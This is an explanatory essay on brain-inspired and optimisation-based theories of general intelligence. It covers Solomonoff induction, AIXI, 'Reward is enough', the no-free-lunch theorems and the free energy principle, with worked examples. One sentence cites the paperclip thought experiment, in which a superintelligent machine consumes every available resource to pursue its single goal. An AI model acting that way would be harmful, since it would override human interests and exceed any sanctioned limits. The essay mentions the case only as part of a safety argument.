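# Brain-inspired and general optimisation theories of intelligence, and what they explain about AI progress

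## The question and the terms it uses

Theories of general intelligence try to explain what a system must have or do to handle the full range of mental work that people do. Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed such theories, but disagree about the fundamentals. Some derive perception, planning and memory from a single principle. Others think that the brain contains something today's machines lack, or that intelligence is a collection of distinct procedures that no single principle covers. The disagreement matters for what engineers should build to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do this full range of work, and for how to interpret AI progress so far.

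Neither current AI nor brain anatomy settles whether intelligence needs one general method or several specialised ones. One training procedure can now produce a single artificial neural network that writes software, proves theorems and describes photographs. That procedure is enough for those abilities, but it may not be enough for everything else people do, and other procedures might also work. A network that looks uniform from outside may also contain many different learned procedures once it is trained. The brain has anatomically distinct parts, including the folded outer cortex, the hippocampus (which new memories depend on), the cerebellum (which keeps movement smooth) and the brainstem (which runs breathing and heartbeat). This is how evolution built one kind of intelligence, and the separate parts may or may not learn in the same way.

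### A small network, taken apart

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. *Deep learning for computational biology*, a 2016 review, describes the standard form, in which each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

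Take a strip of five cells, each light (0) or dark (1), and the task of counting how many neighbouring pairs are both dark. For the strip dark, dark, light, dark, dark the answer is 2. A network for this task can have four units, one for each neighbouring pair, and each unit computes

h = max(0, u × left cell + v × right cell + t)

with the same three adjustable numbers u, v and t at every position. The output is the sum of the four values of h. This fixed layout of parts and connections, which the designer chooses before learning starts, is the architecture.

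The objective is the quantity that training lowers or raises. Researchers also call it a loss or cost when lower is better, and a reward when higher is better. Here it can be the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over many strips. Optimisation means adjusting the weights step by step so that this quantity falls.

The learning algorithm is the rule for making each adjustment. The usual one is gradient descent, which works out how steeply the error rises or falls as each number increases, then moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the error.

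new value = old value − step size × slope

Suppose u and v start at 0.8 and t at −0.6. For the strip above, the four units give 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, so the output is 2.4 and the squared error is 0.16. The slopes are 2.4 for both u and v, and 3.2 for t. With a step size of 0.01, u and v move to 0.776 and t moves to −0.632. The output drops to 2.128 and the squared error to about 0.016. Training repeats this over many strips.

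An engineer could change the learning algorithm while keeping the architecture and objective. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, describe a method nicknamed "twiddle", which nudges one weight at a time, keeping the change if the error falls and reversing it if not. That would work for three weights but is very slow for a large network. Backpropagation, the standard method for networks with many layers, calculates the slope for every weight in one pass from the last layer back to the first.

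One setting that gets every strip right is u = 1, v = 1 and t = −1. Each unit then gives 1 when both of its cells are dark and 0 otherwise, which is the logical test "this and that". If training arrives at such a setting, the test is a learned mechanism: a procedure that training has produced inside the network and that no one wrote by hand. (The example has an old precedent. In 1943, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as logic devices that are either on or off, and so laid the foundation for artificial neural networks.)

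Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. The small network has a strong inductive bias because it applies the same three numbers everywhere along the strip. A fully connected network, with every unit connected to all five cells, would have 24 adjustable numbers. If the dark cells in every training strip lie among the first three, both networks can fit those strips perfectly. The small network will then also count correctly at the far right, because it applies the same test there. In the fully connected network, the weights from the last two cells keep their starting values because their inputs were always zero, so the network may miscount new strips in which those cells are dark.

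An inductive bias helps when it matches the task. Convolutional networks, for example, share weights across positions in an image. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* that indifference to position suits naming an object but is wrong for locating one.

A large language model (LLM) has the same ingredients on a far larger scale, with billions of weights. Its usual architecture, the transformer, stacks many layers of the same design. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to give a probability to every possible next token. The objective is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This value is 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. After this stage, called pretraining, engineers train the network further on feedback. People or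 other models rate its answers, or a program checks whether its code runs, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards that follow actions) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The "one procedure" behind today's systems therefore uses at least two objectives in sequence.

### Two questions inside one

Researchers often mix two questions when they contrast brain-inspired AI with general-purpose AI: how many principles general intelligence rests on, and whether to look for them in the brain. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, and he does not derive these general methods from the brain. The neuroscientist Karl Friston also proposes a single principle, but presents it as a theory of how brains work.

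| Position | How many principles? | Look in the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Friston, neuroscientist | One: living things keep surprise low | Yes |
| Jacob Cannell, writer on AI | One: a general-purpose learning machine | Yes |
| Sutton, reinforcement learning researcher | One family: search and learning, scaled up | No |
| Steve Byrnes, AI safety researcher | A learner plus a built-in teacher | Yes |
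| Yann LeCun, deep learning researcher | Several modules around a world model | Partly |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Several, including explicit symbols | Partly, mostly in human thought |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer | Many | Partly, mostly in human thought |

The single-framework view is the claim that one objective or one learning principle accounts for all the main abilities of an intelligent system. The several-algorithms view is the claim that general intelligence needs distinct procedures that do not reduce to one another. Minsky stated the several-algorithms view bluntly in the *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* part of *The Society of Mind*, where he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

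No one in the table combines several principles without regard to the brain, but Wang (2007) describes a "hybrid" route that does so in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field that he still updates. This route builds each mental function separately, with whatever technique suits it, then connects the results. Wang says the difficulty is making the techniques compatible. A "unified" route builds everything from one core technique, and the difficulty there is that the core must be versatile enough.

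The second question also has more than two answers. Wang distinguishes projects that copy the brain's structure from those that copy human behaviour, problem-solving capability, mental functions or rational principles. A project can therefore learn a great deal from people while ignoring neurons. Neural networks descend from a model of brain cells, but Marblestone and colleagues attribute many of the later advances in training them to the mathematics of efficient optimisation rather than to neuroscience. A method's ancestry is therefore a poor guide to how much it owes to neuroscience. The label "brain-inspired" is useful only where a method takes something from a finding about brains and works better, or differently, because of it.

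### Four places where a system can be uniform

"One principle" is still ambiguous, because it can mean a single objective, learning algorithm, architecture or learned mechanism. Designers specify the first three, as *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* notes for image networks, and training produces the fourth. A system can be uniform at one level and varied at another.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), for example, lists six modules in LeCun's proposed architecture: a configurator that sets the others up for a task, perception, a world model that predicts what will happen, a cost module, an actor that proposes actions, and a short-term memory. The architecture is varied, but every module is differentiable, meaning that slopes like those in the small network can pass through it, so one gradient-based method can serve for learning,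 reasoning and planning.

Marblestone and colleagues hypothesise that the brain optimises, as machine learning does, but that different areas optimise different things. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise in a visual scene. These objectives may change as a child grows, starting with simple visual contrasts and moving to faces a bit later. They add that this optimisation runs inside an architecture already specialised for particular problems. Counting the kinds of optimisation in this theory would give a different number from counting the objectives.

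Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents Byrnes's account, in which the learner has largely the same architecture in humans and squirrels. Humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because the built-in teacher rewards different things, giving them different objectives.

LLMs are nearly the reverse, with few objectives, a repetitive architecture and, as far as researchers can tell, many learned mechanisms. One known mechanism is the induction head, a small circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text.

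We can infer surprisingly little about one level from evidence at another. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on modelling altered states of mind with neural networks, cites a large comparison in which networks with qualitatively different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A close match between a network and a brain therefore does not show which objective the brain optimises, so the paper treats Friston's principle as one powerful class of objective among many.

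The neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 scheme helps to keep the levels apart. He proposed that any system that processes information needs three levels of explanation. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses. The implementation level covers how a physical medium carries them out. For the strip of cells, the problem is counting dark pairs, the steps are to test each pair and add up, and the medium is weights on a computer chip. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birds, which all face the same aerodynamic problem but solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring in different species.

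Marr's scheme can apply either to a learning system's training or to what the system has learned. Hamrick and Mohamed apply it to training. Their example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. The problem is to maximise reward, and the algorithm is the rule that updates the program's estimates of future reward. Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to the finished LLM, where the algorithm is whatever procedure the network has learned. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) draws this distinction explicitly. The distinction matters for the argument between the single-framework and several-algorithms views, because intelligence may require a system to learn several algorithms even if a single algorithm is enough to train it.

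The same confusion appears in criticism of AI systems. Marcus objected that DQN does not really know what a ball or a paddle is. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this could be a complaint about the objective, which rewards points rather than the discovery of objects, or about the network, whose representations may be poorly suited to separate objects. The first complaint calls for a new objective and the second for a new architecture. Hamrick and Mohamed make a similar point about symbols and neural networks, using the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A program can search through routes in explicit symbolic steps, guided by rules of thumb from a neural network, so it can't be classed as only symbolic or only neural.

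De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) write that there is no formal framework yet for comparing AGI architectures, and they propose one in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*. Their starting point is that two AI agents can share a layout and differ in everything that happens inside its parts. They compare this to a car assembly line, where the order of the stages can stay the same whether a worker or a robot tightens the bolts.

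### What "explains AI progress" can mean

In the weakest sense, explaining a result means redescribing it in the theory's terms once it is known. This is very easy to do with optimisation. Marblestone and colleagues observe that physicists describe the laws of nature as minimising a quantity, and that evolution optimises fitness, so calling the brain an optimiser means little by itself. Two further claims, which experiments could contradict, give their hypothesis its content. One is that the brain can work out how neurons deep inside a network contributed to an outcome. The other is that it has machinery for specifying which objective its networks pursue.

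A theory that tells engineers what to build does more than redescribe past results. Sutton first redescribes the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as repeated cases in which other methods outperformed hand-built knowledge. He then advises designers to leave out what they know about space, objects or symmetry, and to build in only methods that can discover such things. Engineers can test this advice by comparing systems that follow it with systems that don't.

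The most demanding sense is prediction, and an objective alone can support some predictions. McCoy and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report the results for GPT-4, a model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which is rarer in writing. On a simple cipher, it scored 51% when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Explanation by objective succeeds here in predicting a pattern of errors that follows from pretraining, but this success doesn't indicate how quickly later models would improve.

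Forecasting what comes next, and how fast, requires more than an objective. Sutton's premise that computing power keeps getting cheaper suggests the direction of progress but not when any particular ability will arrive. Byrnes, in Asterisk's account, expects that LLMs will not scale to true general intelligence and that researchers will converge on an architecture like the brain's, one that keeps updating its world model as it learns. His forecast doesn't include a date either, so slow progress would not count against it, but an LLM reaching general intelligence would.

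## Theories that give an agent a single objective

The most general form of the single-framework view comes from mathematics, not from studies of the brain. It describes an agent whose one objective is to collect as much reward as possible in a world it knows nothing about. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff worked out how such an agent should predict, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this work to how it should act.

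### Prediction: Solomonoff induction

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say the next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The data cannot rule it out, and people prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

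Solomonoff induction makes this preference exact. Every possible explanation of the data becomes a computer program that prints the data, and a program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method keeps every program that fits, instead of choosing one. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x

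Here x is the string of bits seen so far, ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is a universal machine, meaning a fixed reference computer that can run any program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x), which is the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the program's weight. Loss here is the LLM pretraining objective measured in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the bit that came next. If a program has weight w and gives the data the probability μ(x), then M(x) is at least w × μ(x), because M(x) is a sum that includes this program's share. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the program's by at most −log₂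 w. If the best predictor is a program of 100 bits, not knowing this in advance adds at most 100 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence runs.

Occam's razor contributes less here than it seems to. The proof requires every program to have some positive weight, which is also true of other weightings. Sterkenburg concludes that the method is reliable because it includes every program, and that it's unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

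### Action: AIXI

A predictor doesn't choose anything. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define an agent, now called AIXI. The agent works in cycles. In each one it sends out an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a reward r. A candidate world is now a program q that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards. The whole agent fits on one line, whose parts *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

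aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The brackets after each operator show what it ranges over, "arg max" means the action with the highest value, and m is the last cycle of the agent's life. The final sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, produces exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ.

In AIXI, perception, memory and planning have no objectives of their own. Perception happens in the final sum, where each observation removes the programs that fail to produce it and so narrows down what the world could be. Memory is the history from cycle 1 to cycle k − 1, and AIXI never forgets any of it because every remaining program has to reproduce it all. Planning is the alternation of max and Σ, in which each Σ averages over the world's possible responses and each max picks the best action available at that point.

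Suppose that only two programs fit everything so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each by the total of 5/32 gives 0.8 and 0.2. The agent can go left or right, with these rewards:

| Action | World of 3 bits (0.8) | World of 5 bits (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.44 |

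Going right is the better action, even though going left is better in the world that is four times as likely. If going right then brings a reward of 0.3, the 5-bit program's prediction was false, so AIXI rules that program out and goes left from then on.

With two cycles to go, the calculation must include what the agent will do once it knows which world it is in. Going right first is worth 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.5) + 0.2 × (1.0 + 1.0) = 1.04. Going left first is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 0.2 × (0 + 1.0) = 1.00.

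AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable worlds with these weights, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. Another agent may still do better in a particular world. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. By the thirteenth note, saying yes is clearly the intelligent choice, even if he secretly plans to shoot anyone who accepts that note.

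The theory has one objective, but predicting and planning are separate procedures in its equation. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work in which the predictor could, in principle, also do most of the planning.

### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

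Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in an environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. If the two worlds above were the only ones and lasted one cycle, an agent that always goes left would score 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625, and one that always goes right would score 1/8 × 0.3 + 1/32 × 1.0 = 0.069.

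On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. Deep Blue excels at chess, one fairly complex environment, but fails in the many simple ones where the table helps. AIXI has the highest possible score because they derived the measure from its equations.

K is uncomputable, so turning the definition into a practical test is "not straightforward", as Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting them this way.

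A deeper problem is that program length depends on the reference machine. Legg and Hutter treat this as minor, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed extra program. Small differences can still change a decision. If another machine needed 6 bits instead of 5 for the longer world above, the normalised weights would be 0.89 and 0.11, and left would beat right by 0.44 to 0.38. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, with a suitable choice of machine, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable agent can score close to the maximum.

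In pure prediction, data gradually correct a bad starting weight, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never collect the data it needs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic" set of weights that keeps AIXI following any given computable policy, as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some positive level. If the worlds with the most weight are ones where any departure from the policy ends all reward, AIXI never departs from it and never finds out that it was wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a candidate world at random according to the current weights and acts as if it were the true one. The AIXI equation doesn't include this step, so a designer has to add it.

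### "Reward is enough"

AIXI is defined over all computable worlds and has no limit on its computing power. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a claim about agents with limited memory and time, each in a single environment. Their hypothesis is that we can explain intelligence, and every ability that belongs to it, as a means of collecting as much reward as possible. The argument has four steps:

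1. A single number, received over time, can express a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, many abilities help with almost any of these goals.
3. An agent that is good enough at collecting reward must therefore have those abilities.
4. Learning by trial and error can, in practice, produce such an agent.

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is less hunger. The squirrel needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find them again, planning to decide where to bury them, and some social intelligence to mislead thieves. Another example is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may have to understand tides, persuade people to help, or found a company. The exact reward should therefore matter little if the world is complicated enough.

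The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to fit the solutions together. AlphaZero learned all of these skills in one system, and the same method produced different skills in chess. This supports the claim that one reward can produce many abilities, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because each trained system had only the abilities its own game rewarded. Silver and colleagues accept that such environments are far narrower than the natural world.

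Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with several conflicting aims needs a vector of rewards, with one number for each aim, rather than a single number. Suppose an agent has three options, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) in food and safety. Any weighted average of the two values gives at least one of the first two options a score of 5 or more, and gives the balanced option only 4. No choice of weights therefore selects the balanced option, even if the agent needs some of both.

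This argument rules out weighted averages but is weaker against single numbers in general, because a reward equal to the smaller of the two values would select the balanced option. Some preferences can't be reduced to a single number, however. If any gain in safety, however tiny, outranks any amount of food, and both vary continuously, no single number can reproduce the ranking. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) also cites results suggesting that a reward function may be unable to express every ranking of behaviours. But this doesn't show that an agent needs such preferences to be intelligent, and Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation.

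They think an agent that has only ever seen one combined number would struggle more when the balance between its aims shifts, because it has no basis for adjusting. An agent that tracks food and safety separately can learn in advance what to do under different balances between the two.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that the brain does not have a single reward. Hunger, thirst, pain and social contact have separate biological signals and work on different timescales, and the value the brain assigns to food rises and falls with hunger. Dopamine, the obvious candidate for a universal reward signal, appears to encode the difference between expected and actual reward, not the reward itself. Evolution optimises a single quantity, reproductive success, but it has done so by producing animals with many objectives.

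Silver and colleagues can accept nearly all of this. They also distinguish the fitness that shaped a baby's brain from the internal rewards that guide the child's later learning. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal ones, but they think it more practical to design those in from the start. Both sides can therefore agree that one outer objective may produce many inner ones, but they disagree about which an engineer should specify. Vamplew and colleagues also have a safety reason for their choice, because the pebble collector resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told only to make paperclips, consumes every available resource to do so.

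**Is the claim informative?** TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objects that the paper repeats its thesis instead of giving specific evidence. The complaint has some force because, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, someone can write down a reward that any given behaviour maximises. The paper's inference that a successful agent has the abilities its world requires is also close to true by definition.

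"Reward is enough" claims more than that an agent can learn to recognise objects when rewarded for doing so. It predicts that perception, language and other abilities will appear under many different rewards that are not defined in terms of those abilities. An experiment could contradict this if agents trained on unrelated rewards in the same rich world shared few abilities. The hypothesis is also meant to explain why an ability exists, for example that animals tell crocodiles from logs because mistakes are fatal. Slides from a McGill University course present the paper more modestly, as a thought experiment about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching problem.

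The remaining uncertainty is mostly about learning. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning can fail in some artificial environments. They also say an agent may learn faster by predicting its observations or watching others. This makes the hypothesis more plausible, but reward itself then explains less, since much of what the agent knows could come from prediction. They maintain that prediction alone isn't enough, because it doesn't tell an agent how to act. They similarly object that minimising surprise, the objective in Friston's free energy principle, cannot direct an agent towards a broad range of goals. Low surprise can be treated as an internal reward, but *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that internal rewards explain behaviour after the fact and are hard to test.

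### What AIXI leaves to the engineer

Hutter (2003) says in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI's major drawback is that no computer can run it, however fast. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the underlying argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because this procedure is itself a program, and another predictor that follows it predicts every bit.

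*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the rival takes about as long to compute as the predictor it defeats. If the rival is added to the mixture, a new rival defeats the new mixture. Every predictor that runs on a real computer must therefore do badly on some patterns that another program could predict, and someone has to choose which patterns to give up.

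Hutter's computable version of AIXI limits the agent to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. It is at least as good as any other agent within those limits, but its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. With a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, 2^l is around 10³⁰.

Versions of AIXI that need less computation replace parts of the theory. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the sum over all programs with context tree weighting, an efficient average over models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The system also uses Monte Carlo tree search to sample possible futures instead of examining them all, as AIXI would. The designers had to decide how far back the models look and how many futures to sample. The system cannot detect patterns outside the chosen models, even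 those that a general-purpose program could express simply.

LLM training may be a different kind of approximation. If training sequences come from many sources, each with its own probability, a network that reaches the lowest possible prediction loss behaves like a weighted mixture of those sources, much as Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted mixture of programs. Genewein and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that pretraining on a vast range of text, combined with planning, could achieve much of what general intelligence requires. They say the case is incomplete, and that the theory has arguably contributed little to the development of modern AI.

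Real networks only come close to the lowest loss, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much error this can add. For a source with weight w, the exact mixture's total squared error stays within the order of log(1/w). A predictor that diverges from the mixture by a small amount η can have extra error of the order of η/w. For a source with a weight of one in a million, log₂(1/w) is about 20, but η/w with η = 0.01 is 10,000. Rare sources contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so a network can be badly wrong about them and still have a nearly optimal average loss. How well it handles a kind of problem therefore depends heavily on how often similar problems occur in its training data. The theory doesn't specify that frequency, which depends on whoever collects the data.

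The same gap appears in planning. Sutton's bitter lesson favours general search and learning, but Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, including in chess. They credit the gains to more efficient search, which uses better inductive biases, rules of thumb and learned estimates of which positions are promising. AIXI's equation defines the ideal that these shortcuts approximate, but it doesn't identify which shortcuts will work.

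AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable world can contain it. Because it considers only computable worlds, it also can't represent itself or another agent like it as part of its surroundings. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that can.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another objection would apply to any general-purpose learner, regardless of its computing power. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to show that no learner is better than any other overall, and that each kind of problem therefore needs its own specialised method.

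There are four possible strips of two cells if each cell is either light or dark. If each strip gets a label of 0 or 1, there are 16 ways to label all four. A learner sees the labels of three strips and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 labelings fit the labels it has seen, and one gives the fourth strip a 0 while the other gives it a 1. If all 16 labelings are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever reasoning led to it.

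David Wolpert's 1996 theorem generalises this. Averaged over a uniform distribution on all possible learning problems, every learner has the same accuracy on examples it has not seen, which is 50% when there are two labels. The result depends on the uniform distribution, under which the training data provide no evidence about unseen examples. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

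That reply needs evidence that real problems are not uniformly distributed either. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide some in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Under a uniform distribution, almost all data is patternless, and at most one string in about 500,000 can be described in 20 fewer bits than it contains. Goldblum and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for such data, showing that no model of limited size can do noticeably better than chance once the dataset is large enough. They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables, and most of the labels shrank far more than random ones could.

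Networks also seem to favour the kind of simplicity that real data have. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image and gave it to a convolutional network, a design meant for photographs. The network still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. In another test, the probability that the 2020 language model GPT-3 gave to a number sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, which is close to Solomonoff's weighting. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than chance would. Part of the preference must therefore come from the architecture and its starting weights.

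Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the advice, often drawn from the theorems, that an expert must pick a suitable learner for each problem. They calculate that a program could instead choose the best of 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 held-out examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data of the same kind would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

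This does not prove that one learner is best for every real task. By another no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes no distribution over problems, every learner has some task where it does badly and another learner succeeds. Structured data make such tasks less common in practice but do not eliminate them. Goldblum and colleagues give the current example of transformers, which spend a limited amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many short, simple algorithms that need more steps. The transformers they discuss failed at simple problems with a recursive structure. They suggest giving later models external memory and the ability to compute for longer on harder inputs.

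## The free energy principle

Unlike Silver and colleagues, who start from reward, Karl Friston starts from survival. A living thing persists only in a narrow range of conditions. A fish stays in water, for example, and a human body stays close to 37°C. Conditions outside that range are rare for the creature and, in a technical sense, surprising. Friston's free energy principle holds that any system that persists like this behaves as if it were keeping its surprise low. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a proposed unified theory of the brain that covers action, perception and learning.

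### Variational free energy

The theory treats an organism as having a generative model, which specifies how likely each hidden state s of the world is, p(s), and how likely each observation o is in that state, p(o | s). The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), measured in nats. An LLM's pretraining loss on one token is the same quantity, with the next token as the observation.

To compute surprise exactly, the organism would have to add up every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is impossible for something as rich as a visual scene. Variational free energy, F, is a substitute that it can compute from its model and its current belief q(s), a set of probabilities for the hidden states. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) gives the derivation:

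−ln p(o) = −ln Σ q(s) × [p(o, s) / q(s)] ≤ −Σ q(s) × ln [p(o, s) / q(s)] = F

The sums run over all hidden states. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. F is therefore never less than the surprise, and it splits into two parts:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − Σ q(s) × ln p(o | s)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ q × ln(q/p), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first part of F is complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is inaccuracy, which measures how badly the belief accounts for the observation. *Demonstrating the Continual Learning Capabilities and Practical Application of Discrete-Time Active Inference* (2024) describes the result as a balance between simple models and accurate predictions.

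Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it rained overnight. The grass is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.2 if it didn't. In the morning the grass is wet. If the belief stays at 0.3, complexity is zero and inaccuracy is −(0.3 × ln 0.9 + 0.7 × ln 0.2), or about 1.16 nats. Other beliefs give other totals:

| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
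| 0.30 (unchanged) | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 (correct posterior) | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 (overreaction) | 0.79 | 0.26 | 1.05 |

The overall probability of wet grass is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Bayes' rule gives the correct new belief, called the posterior, as 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. This belief has the lowest free energy, which equals the surprise of wet grass, −ln 0.41, or about 0.89 nats.

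A second way of writing F, which *Sensorimotor Visual Perception on Embodied System Using Free Energy Principle* (2020) uses, shows why the minimum falls there:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is the distance between the belief and the correct posterior, and the second is the surprise. The distance is 0.27 nats when the belief is 0.3, and zero when the belief equals the posterior.

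In this theory, perception adjusts beliefs to close that distance. It can't reduce the surprise of an observation that has already happened, but action can reduce later surprise by changing what the organism senses next. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.95 to feeling warm and 0.05 to feeling cold. Feeling cold then has a surprise of about 3.0 nats, and feeling warm about 0.05, so a cold person who warms up by walking into the sun removes almost all of the surprise. The model works as a goal here, because the person acts to make its prediction come true. Friston calls this combined account of perception and action active inference.

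Learning changes the model to reduce average surprise. If the grass is wet on 60% of mornings, a model that predicts 41% has an average surprise of 0.75 nats. Raising the prior chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.57 raises the prediction to 60% and lowers the average surprise to 0.67 nats. Memory doesn't need a separate objective. The current belief becomes the prior for the next moment, and the model's parameters store what the organism has learned over a longer time.

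### Expected free energy and planning

Variational free energy needs an observation, but planning is about observations that haven't happened yet. Active inference therefore scores each policy, meaning a sequence of actions, by its expected free energy G:

G(policy) = −(expected ln p*(o)) − (expected information gain)

The distribution p* gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) explains that the agent looks for policies that should produce those observations. Information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about hidden states. The best policy has the lowest G.

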